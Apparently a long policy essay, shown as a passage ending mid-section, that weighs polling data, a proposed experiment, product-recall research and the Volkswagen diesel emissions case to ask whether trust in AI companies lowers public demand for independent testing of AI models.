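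This result considerably weakens the simple version of the claim, though less than it first appears. The analysis held perceived risk constant. If trust reduces support for regulation by making AI seem less dangerous, that adjustment removes that effect, so the right comparison is with the smaller AIMS coefficients, which show 0.14 less support for slowing and no difference for bans. About four in ten respondents also failed an attention check, and careless answers tend to weaken correlations.

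Trust did seem to affect whom people wanted in charge. Lundgren and Tallberg had respondents choose between pairs of proposals, some of which left the rules to governments and some to technology firms. Respondents who trusted the firms more favoured government less strongly, though they still slightly preferred it. Similarly, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) cites a 2024 study of US adults in which those with more trust in technology corporations preferred more self-regulation. People who trust a company more can therefore want just as many rules but be more willing to let the company write them. This matters a good deal for independent evaluation, because a developer that writes its own rules can decide that a self-report is enough.

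The survey question closest to asking about testing is in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), which reports a survey of 2,000 US adults from March and April 2025. Respondents rated how important it was that a responsible entity monitor the most capable AI systems for safety and oversee them, and said whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems. Each extra point of importance was associated with about 9% lower odds of choosing private firms over "none of the above", so someone who rated monitoring 10 had about 38% lower odds than someone who rated it 5.

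Substitution predicts this direction, and the question is at least about monitoring. But people could choose only one option, so someone who picked private firms may have had little faith in them and even less in the government, while someone who picked a partnership between the two may have trusted companies a great deal. Sargent and colleagues also used the importance people gave to monitoring to predict whom they trusted, and this again doesn't show which came first.

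In a Gallup survey, 30% of people who wanted to keep safety rules trusted AI, compared with 56% of those who wanted AI developed as fast as possible. This is consistent with the idea that trust in AI reduces demand for rules, but the result doesn't measure trust in the companies that develop AI.

Another problem with asking people directly whether they support outside testing is that nearly everyone says yes. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* found that 89% of US adults backed independent review of the most powerful systems before release. If, for illustration, 30% of adults trust AI companies, then 63% of that group would support review even if it included all of the 11% who opposed it. Trust evidently doesn't make most people reject outside testing when the poll attaches no cost to it, but it might still make them less willing to pay or wait for it.

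### An experiment that would settle the matter

To find out whether trust lowers demand for testing, researchers need to randomly vary people's trust and measure how much testing they want. Existing experiments do parts of this. Prissé and colleagues varied what people read about AI companies but did not measure demand for testing. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered in June 2026, randomly assigns people to different videos and measures their support for AI regulation. It also measures behaviour by recording whether they opt in to training.

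A suitable experiment would combine the two. Everyone would read about the same new model from the same invented developer, but different groups would learn different things about the developer's record:

- nothing
- outsiders tested its earlier models and found no serious faults
- outsiders tested its earlier models and found serious faults
- its earlier models have caused no known problems, but no outsider has tested them
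- nothing about its record, but a clear and friendly explanation of how its technology works

Participants would rate their trust in the developer and estimate the chance that the new model has a serious fault. They would then have to give something up to have the model tested. For example, each might receive $10 to bet on the model's answers being right, and could first spend some of it on an outside evaluator's report. To learn what people want as voters, researchers could ask how many weeks they would delay the model's release for a test, or have them divide a fixed number of inspections among several developers.

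If only the group that read about clean outside tests bought fewer reports, people would be relying on trust appropriately, because they would have evidence for it. If the people who read about an untested record or a friendly explanation also bought fewer, they would be substituting trust for checks without any evidence that the developer deserved it. If trust rose but purchases didn't fall, the claim that trust lowers demand for checks would be wrong, at least for these people and stakes.

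The experiment should also separately vary how dangerous the model's job is. Half of each group could learn that the model edits emails, and the other half that it runs commands on people's computers. If the more dangerous job alone made people trust the developer less, perceived risk would be affecting trust, as in the second reading of the AIMS results.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the information raises trust by half a standard deviation, and each standard deviation of trust lowers demand for testing by 0.27 standard deviations, as it did support for slowing AI. Demand would then fall by 0.135 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of D standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need about 15.7 ÷ D² people in each group, which is roughly 860 for this effect. If the true figure is 0.14 instead of 0.27, they need about 3,200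 in each group, and a null result from a few hundred people would be weak evidence that trust has no effect. They would also need to repeat the experiment with the hospital managers and officials who decide whether to order a test, since these people may behave differently from members of the public staking $10.

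## Polls of 2025 and 2026 on trust in AI companies and outside review

Without such an experiment, opinion polls are the best evidence about what the public wants. Across American polls, few people trust AI companies, and a large majority want outsiders to check the companies' models.

### Low trust and high support for checks

In a September 2026 poll of US adults, 3% had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, 29% had not so much and 45% had none at all, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the same poll, 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 people between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of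 error of 3.5 points. Quinnipiac dials random phone numbers and uses live interviewers, so it can reach people who would never join an online survey panel.

Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026. Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment had the support of 89%, and 53% of all adults supported it strongly. Verasight mentioned no cost when it asked about review. Support was similar in both parties, at 91% among Democrats and 87% among Republicans (Verasight, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, 2026).

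For the largest poll, the AI developer Anthropic (2026) had the polling company YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online between 1 November and 11 December 2025. 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, while 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts.

People also prefer independent experts as testers. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a 2025 Gallup survey in which 72% of US adults said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release. Respondents could pick more than one tester, and 48% picked the government and 37% picked the companies themselves.

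Trust depends on what people are trusting a company to do. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Using AI responsibly is a smaller task than deciding how the technology develops, which may be why Gallup's figure is higher than Anthropic's 15%.

Trust in what AI tells people is higher still. The research organisation NORC surveyed 1,090 adults in November 2025, while Anthropic's survey was under way. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 50% had some or a lot of trust in the information AI provides. If both surveys are right, at least 35% of adults trust AI's answers without trusting AI companies to make the big decisions. Some of them may still think the companies make good products. But many people probably trust AI because they have used it, rather than because they think highly of the company behind it.

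### What two percentages can prove

High support for checks among a distrustful public doesn't show that distrust causes the support. Testing that requires comparing people who trust the companies with people who don't, and the headline figures only limit what that comparison could show.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 24% of adults trusted the leaders and 86% backed the standards. Those figures add up to 110%, so at least 10% of adults must have given both answers, which is at least 42% of those who trusted the leaders (10 ÷ 24). Sampling error could move the 10% by about 4 points.

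The totals are consistent with opposite conclusions about how trust affects demand for the standards. If only 42% of trusting people wanted the standards, the minimum possible, then 100% of everyone else would want them, and trust would appear to weaken demand greatly. If all the trusting people wanted them, then 82% of everyone else would too (62 ÷ 76), and trust would appear to strengthen demand.

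Nine percent of respondents opposed independent standards. Even if all of them trusted AI leaders, they would make up only 38% of the people who do, so most people who trust AI leaders don't oppose the standards.

The same calculation gives a weaker limit for the Gallup survey and none at all for Anthropic's:

| Poll | Trust | Want checks or rules | Smallest possible share of trusting people who want them |
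|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 24% trust AI company leaders | 86% want independent safety standards | 42% |
| Vigers and Lall | 31% trust AI | 80% want to keep safety rules | 35% |
| Anthropic | 15% trust AI companies to decide | 71% want government involved | 0% |

The Gallup survey allows more than a minimum estimate, because Vigers and Lall also report what share of people on each side of the question trusted AI. Out of every 100 adults, 80 wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Of those 80, 30% (24 people) trusted AI. In total, 31 of the 100 trusted AI, so about 77% of those who trusted it wanted to keep the rules (24 ÷ 31). About 81% of the other 69 also wanted to keep them (56 ÷ 69).

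Rounding and sampling error could explain the 4-point gap. The difference was clearer on speed: about 16% of people who trusted AI wanted it developed as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules, compared with 6% of the rest. Trust may therefore turn a minority against rules without changing most people's support for them. But the trust question was about AI making fair and unbiased decisions, and someone can trust a model to do that while thinking poorly of its developer.

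Differences between the parties also suggest that trust in AI is only weakly linked to support for regulation. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 adults from July and August 2026. In late 2024, Democrats were more confident than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest (56% to 45%). By August 2026, Republicans were more confident (56% to 44%). Yet 57% of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated in 2026, only 5 points fewer than Democrats. Republicans tend to be warier of regulation in general, so trust in AI may explain less than the full 5 points.

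Overall, most voters in these polls neither trust the AI companies nor oppose outside testing of frontier models. So if American law doesn't require that testing, the reason can't be that most voters trust the companies too much to want it.

### People who use AI every day

Heavy users provide some of the best evidence that trust in AI companies doesn't simply replace the desire for outside review. Anthropic looked separately at 2,717 people who used AI at least once a day for work and as often in their personal lives, a group that makes up about 6% of Americans. They trusted every institution in the survey, including AI companies, more than the public did, and were much less likely to say that AI development should slow down or stop. But 74% of them wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of the public. Their views on eight policy areas, including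 privacy and child safety, were almost the same as everyone else's.

Daily users very probably want government involvement at least as much as other people do, even allowing for sampling error. The margin of error is 0.6 points for the whole sample, which implies about 2.6 points for a group of this size. If people stopped wanting oversight as they came to trust AI companies, fewer than 71% of daily users should have wanted government involvement.

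Bullock and colleagues found that Americans who trusted AI companies were less keen on slowing AI. Anthropic's daily users fit that pattern, but their reluctance didn't extend to oversight. People who like a technology have an obvious reason to oppose slowing it, but that doesn't give them a reason to oppose oversight.

Still, comparing two groups can easily miss an effect on individuals. Suppose that 30% of daily users and 15% of the public trust AI companies, and that trusting the companies makes a person 20 points less likely to want government involvement. Even this large effect would put daily users' support for government involvement only 3 points below the public's (15% of 20), and other differences between the groups could hide a gap that small.

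Daily users differ from the public in many ways that could affect their support for regulation. They are disproportionately young, male, urban, employed and university-educated, and nearly two-thirds say they take up new technology early, compared with 30% of the public. Education alone could raise their support. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a 2025 survey across the 50 US states in which 46% of college graduates worried that federal AI regulation wouldn't go far enough, compared with 34% of people with no more than a high school education. Daily users also trust governments more. In the AIMS survey, people who trusted governments more also supported slowing AI more, once trust in companies and in AI was held constant, so daily users' trust in governments could offset the effect of their trust in companies.

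The question was also vague. People who want the government to pay for data centres and people who want every model tested could both say the government should be "involved" in the development and regulation of AI.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which doesn't sell AI, got a slightly different result. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults from June and July 2026 that split people by how often they had used AI in the past month:

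| Has the government done enough to regulate AI? | Never used AI | Used it once to a few times | Used it many times or almost daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| About the right amount | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| Too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |

Heavy users were 8 points less likely than non-users to say the government had done too little. With groups this small, chance alone could produce a gap of about 9 points. The centre found a similar gap in the spring, 60% of heavy users against 67% of non-users, but it interviewed mostly the same people both times.

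If the gap is real, it suggests a mild kind of substitution, in which heavy users are more content with existing rules. Their trust doesn't seem to have turned them against regulation, since a smaller share of them than of non-users thought the government had done too much.

Both comparisons sort people by how much they use AI, which is only a rough guide to trust. Use and trust do go together. NORC found that 80% of daily users trusted information from AI, compared with 20% of people who had never used it. But some people use AI because they trust it, others come to trust it by using it, and the polls can't distinguish between them. People in either group may also trust AI without trusting its developer.

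### Britain and other countries

British polling shows much the same. Imogen Parker is an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which argues for stronger regulation of AI. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) describes the institute's survey of 1,928 UK adults in late 2025. In the survey, 82% supported mandatory safety testing, and 89% agreed that AI products "should not be rolled out until they are proved to be safe", even if that slows things down. Just over half (51%) said they didn't trust large technology companies to act in the public interest.

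Britons were apparently less distrustful than the Americans in the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of whom had little or no trust in AI leaders, but they supported testing about as much. If demand for testing came mainly from distrust of companies, we would expect less support in Britain. But the comparison is rough, because the British question covered all large technology companies, including social media firms, and asked about the public interest.

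An earlier British survey suggests that checks come before trust. In Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), 72% of 3,513 UK residents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. People don't always predict their own feelings well, but these answers fit Brundage and colleagues' expectation that scrutiny builds trust. They also suggest that a weak law could reduce the pressure for real testing, if it makes people comfortable whether or not anyone enforces it.

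Trust in the regulator varies far more between countries. In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, reported by Stanford HAI, 54% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. The figure was 81% in Singapore and 31% in the United States, the lowest of all. Yet 71% of Americans in Anthropic's survey wanted the government involved. Aghion and colleagues had tried to explain why people ask for regulation from officials they don't trust.

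### How much weight the answers can bear

Most respondents wouldn't see slower AI development as a drawback of safety standards, though the Quinnipiac question seems to present it as one. In the same poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. An AP-NORC poll in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) similarly found that only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Most of these people would get both safety and slower development from a standard that slows AI. A real sacrifice would be giving up something themselves, such as money or early access to a model they want.

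Support also looks weaker when outside checks compete with other measures. Anthropic asked people to pick the three steps that would best ensure AI serves humanity's interest. Holding AI companies legally liable for harm came first with 47%, followed by putting safety ahead of growth with 44%. Independent watchdogs with real power got 29%. People who didn't pick watchdogs may still support them, but a politician with time for only one AI bill would learn more from this ranking than from Verasight's 89%.

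Liability makes a company pay after the harm, which gives companies that expect to pay a reason to test their own models first. Someone who prefers liability may want companies to be careful and not care much who does the testing.

Many respondents also know very little about AI. Rutgers asked people whether 12 statements about it were accurate, and on average they got 48% right, about what they would have scored by guessing. Daily users scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. So using AI doesn't seem to teach people much about how it works, let alone what an evaluation involves.

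Many people say they are unsure when a poll gives them that option. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. In the survey of the 50 states, more than a third weren't sure whether federal regulation would go too far or not far enough. By contrast, the answers to Verasight's question on independent review add up to 100% without any "don't know".

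The demand can be reasonable despite this ignorance, just as a passenger can reasonably want inspectors to check aircraft without knowing what they look for. But the 89% of respondents support a principle rather than any particular test. Most of them couldn't tell a thorough evaluation from a week of light testing by a firm the developer chose, so a developer might satisfy them with very little.

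Poll sponsors also have their own interests. The AI Policy Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, asked about government testing of models before release in a June 2026 poll. It told respondents that the tests would look for dangers such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. This describes some tests fairly and helps people who have never heard of them, but it also makes saying no awkward. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation used more neutral wording in a national survey of 2,509 adults in February 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tells respondents, before presenting proposals, that there is a debate about whether and how much to regulate AI.

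Wording can also favour the industry. In a Google and Ipsos survey described by Stanford HAI, 58% of people across the countries surveyed said it was more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation, while 41% chose protecting industries through regulation. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% of Americans put safety before innovation, according to Claims Journal. The polls had different samples, but they also offered different choices. Google's survey asked people to choose between progress in fields such as medicine and the protection of industries, and the question did not mention safety.

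Anthropic sells AI models, so it might like to show that its heaviest users are relaxed about AI. It also publicly supports mandatory independent testing of frontier models, so a finding that the same users want oversight suits it too. These interests are a reason to be cautious about the comparison of 74% with 71% and to value the Annenberg figures.

Low trust in companies is harder to attribute to a sponsor's interests, because organisations with different interests all found it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, found that Americans ranked technology companies fourth among the bodies that should determine its development, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientists. Anthropic, itself a technology company, found that people trusted such companies least. Quinnipiac, which has no obvious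 stake, also found little trust in them.

### What people do

What people say about testing would matter more if they also avoided untested models or looked up safety results before choosing one. Polls provide only indirect evidence on whether people do this, and that evidence suggests many don't.

Many people use AI without trusting it. In a February poll by YouGov (2026), 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% didn't trust it much or at all. At least 21% of Americans, or a third of those who had used AI, must therefore have used it without trusting it much. NORC found that 20% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had little or no trust in the information it gave them.

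These people may check what the AI tells them, or use it only where mistakes don't matter. They may also have no choice. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use AI. When employees have to use whichever model their company bought, their use of it doesn't show whether they want it tested.

Few people seem to get their information about AI from anyone who tests it. The Future of Life Institute lists social media, traditional news and science communicators among Americans' top sources. In a June 2026 survey of 3,152 adults, Gallup found that more than twice as many had asked an AI for help with the technology as had asked another person. Much of that is presumably harmless, such as asking how to write a better prompt, but someone who asks a chatbot whether it is safe gets something close to the developer's own account.

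The 89% may sincerely want testing even if they use untested models, and their use of those models need not reflect trust in the developer. A buyer who bears only part of the harm, like the one in the example of the $20,000 test, has too little reason to pay for a test even when its total benefit to everyone justifies the cost. The same person could sensibly refuse to pay for that test as a customer and vote for a law that makes the developer pay for it. One customer who gives up a useful model also achieves very little, since the developer will hardly notice, whereas a law would apply to everyone.

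Organisations that buy AI may act more in line with what the public tells pollsters, because they are accountable for the results. Parker cites research in which a large majority of British family doctors saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to using AI, and says many police forces have lacked the confidence to adopt newer biometric technology without proper safeguards. Buyers who relied on a supplier's reputation would have gone ahead. However, Parker is arguing for regulation, and these are the reasons organisations give for hesitating. Records of which models they rejected, and which test results they asked for first, would be much stronger evidence.

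## What recalls do to makers with good reputations

A company may test its product thoroughly even if no customer asks, because it could lose its good reputation over a serious fault. Rhee and Valdez, in *Contextual Factors Surrounding Reputation Damage with Potential Implications for Reputation Repair*, summarise an early version of this idea by the economists Klein and Leffler. A good reputation lets a seller charge more, and the higher price gives it a reason to keep supplying the quality it promised.

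Customers might forgive a company they like, in which case its good reputation would let it get away with carelessness. Recalls, in which a maker withdraws or repairs faulty products already in use, provide evidence on whether customers forgive or punish such a company.

### Car recalls in the United States

*The Liability of Good Reputation* (Rhee and Haunschild, 2006) found that makers with better reputations suffered a larger market penalty in US car recalls from 1975 to 1999. The study tested two opposing predictions. A defect might hurt a highly regarded maker more because buyers expect more from its cars, or less because people are slow to change their minds about which makers are best.

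The penalty was smaller when few other makers had an equally good reputation, presumably because disappointed buyers had no better alternative. It was also smaller for specialist makers. Rhee (2009) reports in *Does Reputation Contribute to Reducing Organizational Errors?* that only severe recalls reduced a maker's sales. A sales manager at Buick told Rhee that a recall gives competitors "a golden chance to show off and advertise their technological superiority".

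It is harder to establish whether this threat makes respected carmakers more careful. Rhee studied 46 makers over the same years, which had 1,853 recalls, about 54% of them severe. Rhee measured reputation using problem ratings from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that surveys car owners about what went wrong with their cars. The ratings were averaged over the previous five years and rescaled so that each year's worst maker scored 0 and its best scored 1. These reputations therefore rested on evidence from outside the company, which most people lack when they judge an AI developer.

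The statistical model predicts a maker's severe recalls from its reputation the year before, holding constant its earlier recalls, its size and several other things. Reputation, R, multiplies the expected number of severe recalls by

exp(2.093R − 2.205R²).

The multiplier is 1.64 for a maker with an average reputation (R = 0.49), 1.37 for a maker one standard deviation above average, and 1.42 for a maker one standard deviation below. Compared with a similar maker of average reputation, a respected maker would therefore have about 16% fewer severe recalls, and a maker with a poor reputation about 13% fewer. Rhee suggests that the best makers worry about damage to their names and the worst know they have to catch up, while those in the middle feel less of either pressure.

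This only weakly supports the idea that a good reputation makes a company careful, since a bad reputation seems to have nearly the same effect. Recalls are also hard to interpret as a measure of care, because a maker that starts looking harder for faults will find more of them and may recall more cars. A fall in recalls can therefore mean either that the cars got better or that the maker stopped looking for faults.

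### What customers make of the company's response

Experiments point the other way from the car data. Dawar and Pillutla (2000), in *Impact of Product-Harm Crises on Brand Equity*, had business students read that laptops had exploded and injured people's hands and faces. For some the maker was Compaq, which students in an earlier test had rated as concerned about its customers, and for others it was Zeos, which they had rated much lower. The students then rated the brand on trust, quality, how likely they were to buy it and similar questions. The table gives the combined score, in standard deviations from the average:

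| What the students read | Compaq | Zeos |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a fault | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| The maker apologised and recalled the laptops | 0.69 | −0.80 |
| The maker gave an ambiguous response | 0.64 | −0.94 |
| The maker stonewalled | 0.43 | −1.20 |

Compaq, which had the good reputation, lost less when it stonewalled (0.42 points) than Zeos did when it apologised and recalled everything (0.74 points). Compaq's loss was not statistically significant, but with only about 20 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss.

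Because Compaq and Zeos differed in more than their concern for customers, Dawar and Pillutla ran another experiment with an invented soft drink, Vesuvio, and told only some of the students that its maker had a spotless record. The crisis groups all read that cans had rusted inside because shops were selling old stock. When the maker gave an ambiguous response, the brand scored 0.40 with the good record and −0.95 without it. When the maker apologised and recalled the cans, the brand with the good record scored 0.66, compared with 0.08 when there had been no fault.

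Dawar and Pillutla also surveyed 178 coffee drinkers during a real crisis, after glass fragments were found in a leading European brand of instant coffee. Among the brand's regular buyers, those who thought the company had acted responsibly were more likely to buy it again, and how dangerous they thought the coffee was made no clear difference. Among buyers of a rival brand, the perceived danger mattered, and whether they thought the company had acted responsibly made no clear difference. A company trying to keep its existing customers may therefore gain more from a good apology than from more testing.

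Later studies also disagree. *When a brand caught fire* (Rea, Wang and Stoner, 2014) found that a strong computer brand lost less than a weak one in a crisis. *Firm/product reputation and new-product recalls* found, like the car study, that a company's good reputation became a liability after a recall, but that a new product's own reputation could reduce the damage. It also found that new products, a category that includes nearly all frontier models, were more likely to be recalled than established ones.

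The findings may differ partly because the reputations were for different things. The carmakers were known for reliability, which a severe defect contradicts. Compaq was known for caring about customers, and a company can live up to that by handling a fault well. The students also had no rival laptop to choose and no money at stake, whereas car buyers could buy from another maker. Lost sales are better evidence of the harm a maker faces than students' ratings are, so I expect a respected maker to lose sales over a serious fault that its customers hear about.

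### The Tylenol poisonings

In autumn 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of Tylenol, a common painkiller, that somebody had laced with cyanide. Its maker, Johnson & Johnson, warned the public, stopped advertising and recalled about 31 million bottles, at a cost of more than $100 million. Tylenol's share of the American painkiller market fell from more than a third to less than a tenth, but the brand recovered most of the loss within about a year. Dawar and Pillutla use the case as their example of a company that took full responsibility.

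In November 1982 the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines in the United States, ordered tamper-resistant packaging for most medicines sold without a prescription. Tylenol returned to the shops that month in packs with three seals. Customers could now look at the seals instead of taking the maker's word that nobody had opened the bottle. Trust in the brand grew along with customers' ability to check the product. The seals may be one reason trust recovered, though the recall and plentiful discount coupons probably helped too.

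In 1986 a woman in New York State died after taking poisoned Tylenol from a sealed package, and Johnson & Johnson stopped selling the capsules over the counter.

The case offers little evidence about how customers treat a careless maker. The poisoner was an outsider, like the shops with old stock in the Vesuvio experiment, and Johnson & Johnson had no lapse to admit. A developer whose model leaked customers' files because nobody had tested it properly could not count on the same sympathy.

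### The toy recalls of 2007

In 2007 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced 212 recalls of toys and other children's products, far more than in earlier years. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2012) found that makers with no recalls also lost a large part of their sales.

About half of that year's toy recalls were for lead, and nearly all the recalled toys came from China. Parents may notice that a part is small enough to choke on, but Freedman, Kearney and Lederman point out in their 2009 working paper that only a test will find lead.

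The working paper compares sales of toys for babies and preschool children in the last three months of each year. At makers with no recalls, sales were about 25% lower in 2007 than in 2005. At makers with recalls, the kinds of toy they had recalled did worse than their other toys, but those other toys did better than toys from makers with no recalls. On these estimates, the recalled kinds of toy did about as badly as toys from makers with no recalls, although the margins of error are wide.

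The most heavily publicised recalls did more damage. Adjusted for sales at the start of the year, Christmas sales fell by 53% for Mattel's Dora the Explorer figures and by 58% for RC2's Thomas the Tank Engine trains. Sales of Mattel toys outside the affected types and brands held up much better. Parents may not have known that Mattel made them, since it sells many toys under the Fisher-Price name, or Mattel may have promoted them more.

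Freedman and colleagues can't say how much of the general fall the recalls caused. Sales of books were flat that year and sales of video games rose, so a weak economy probably doesn't explain all of it. Investors did distinguish between the companies. Between late May and the end of the year, shares in toy companies with recalls lost about 26% of their value, while shares in those without lost about 8%.

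Spillovers like these give each company less reason to check its products. Suppose there are ten toy makers, and a recall by any one of them costs every maker $5 million in sales. An $8 million test that prevents one maker's recall would save the industry $50 million but save the maker paying for it only $5 million, so the maker skips it. A careful maker also benefits less from its care, because it can still lose sales when any of the other nine has a recall.

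Freedman and colleagues conclude that companies invest less in safety than would be best for the industry as a whole, and that they have reason to agree on common standards. In 2008 Congress imposed some, cutting the limit on lead in toy paint from 600 parts per million to 90 and requiring makers to have children's products tested by outside laboratories. Trust fell before checking increased, as one would expect if trust had been reducing the demand for checks. But the recalls had also shown parents that the danger was real, and that alone could explain the demand.

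### When a good name keeps a maker careful

For reputation to discipline a maker, its faults have to become visible, people have to trace them to the maker, and buyers have to be able to leave. Let r be the amount by which checks reduce the chance of a serious fault, v the chance that a fault becomes visible, t the chance that people trace it to the maker, s the share of customers who then leave, and V the profit the maker expects from all its customers. If losing customers is all it fears, checks that cost C are worth buying when

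r × v × t × s × V > C.

Suppose $5 million of checks would cut the chance of a fault by 10 percentage points, and the maker expects $100 million from its customers. If every fault becomes visible, people trace them all to the maker, and all the customers then leave (v, t and s are all 1), the checks save $10 million on average and the maker buys them. If half of all faults become visible, people trace 80% of those to the maker, and half the customers then leave, the checks save only $2 million and the maker doesn't buy them. Each of the three conditions still partly holds, but their combined shortfall removes four-fifths of the incentive.

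It is easy to trace harm back to a developer when the chatbot carries the developer's name. It is harder when a bank builds the model into its own service, since customers may know as little about the developer as parents knew about who owned Fisher-Price. Harm that happens outside a conversation can also be hard to trace. For example, police who find a home-made poison may never learn which model, if any, helped someone make it.

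People who use a chatbot at home can leave within minutes, but a company that has built its software around one model can't, and employees who have to use that model at work have no choice. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and Rhee and Haunschild's results suggest that a maker with few equally respected rivals is penalized less. Airlines that lose faith in Boeing also have few alternatives. People harmed by a model they never used can't punish its developer by leaving. And if buyers decide that every developer's models share the fault, as parents seem to have decided about toys, they have little reason to switch.

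Visibility is the weakest of the three for AI models. An embarrassing answer can spread across the internet in a day, but most users will never encounter a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations. Even an announced fault may attract little attention. In the toy data, when a recall led to more than 100 news articles, sales of that kind of toy fell by about 35% relative to the maker's other toys, while recalls with fewer than ten articles had no detectable effect. But all the widely covered recalls were Mattel's, so something else about Mattel may explain part of the difference.

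Makers can also influence what the public learns about their products. Carmakers tend to announce recalls in clusters, which reduces the damage to their share prices, according to research described in Carlist.my's *Study Shows Manufacturers Delay Recalls Until They Can Do It Together*. Geng and Shi find too few car recalls in China and argue that makers' decisions depend on regulation and on how consumers respond (*Do multinationals discriminate?*, 2024). Volkswagen hid its diesel cars' emissions until outsiders measured them on the road.

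The prospect of heavy punishment can even discourage developers from checking their models. A developer that finds a serious fault has to fix it, disclose it or hide it, and all three are expensive or risky. If nobody else is likely to find such a fault, the developer may prefer not to look.

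## How outside testers caught Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States that met the legal limit on nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but exceeded it on the road. Nitrogen oxides help to form smog and can trigger asthma attacks. Drivers can't tell how much their cars emit, so buyers depended on the official tests, which the cars passed for years. Then a university team drove three diesels around California with measuring equipment on board.

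### How the cars passed

American regulators measure a new car's exhaust in a laboratory, where its wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The main schedule lasts about 31 minutes, covers 17.8 km and never goes above 91 km/h.

Anyone who knows the test's driving schedule can write software that recognises it. Volkswagen's software detected the test from the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, the air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, according to the official notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. A car that speeds up and slows down in exactly the published pattern, while nobody turns the steering wheel, is almost certainly being tested on rollers.

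When the software detected a test, it ran the emission controls in full. On the road it cut them back sharply, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* explains that engineers began designing the engine in 2006 and realised they couldn't meet the new American limit with a diesel that enough Americans would want to buy. Running the controls less may have given drivers better performance or fuel economy.

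Around 2012, parts began to fail in some cars, and engineers suspected that the test mode used to cheat emissions tests was straining the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when the software detected a test. They also added the steering-wheel check to make detection more reliable. Volkswagen installed the change as a repair in cars already on the road, and told regulators and customers that it would improve durability and emissions.

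### The road test

Researchers in Europe had found that diesel cars on the road there emitted on average four to seven times the legal limit. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, wanted to know whether European-style diesels sold in America did the same. Slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) show that the ICCT asked for cars with particular emission controls, not cars from a particular maker. West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received $69,387.

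For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues rented two cars, got a third from a private owner and checked all three for fault codes. They then fitted a portable emissions analyser and drove five routes in and around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, including a motorway, city streets and a mountain road. One car also covered nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. California's regulator tested two of the cars in its own laboratory.

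The team called the cars A, B and C. The university later confirmed in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) that two were Volkswagens. The third was a BMW.

| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the five routes |
|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | About 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
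| C (BMW) | California did not test it | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain road |

On the road, car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much as it had in the laboratory. Real driving is harder on a car than a laboratory test, and the equipment made the cars heavier, but neither explains a difference that large. Even on a route that followed nearly the same Los Angeles streets engineers had used to develop the original official test, car A emitted at least 15 times the limit. The engines were already warm, which should have lowered their emissions.

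Still, the results didn't prove cheating. Car B stayed within the limit on flat motorway at a steady 120 km/h, and the BMW exceeded it in the mountains. Thompson and colleagues had found a large discrepancy but couldn't say what caused it. They discussed possible technical causes, such as the way car A cleaned its soot filter, and confined their conclusions to the three cars.

### From the study to the recalls

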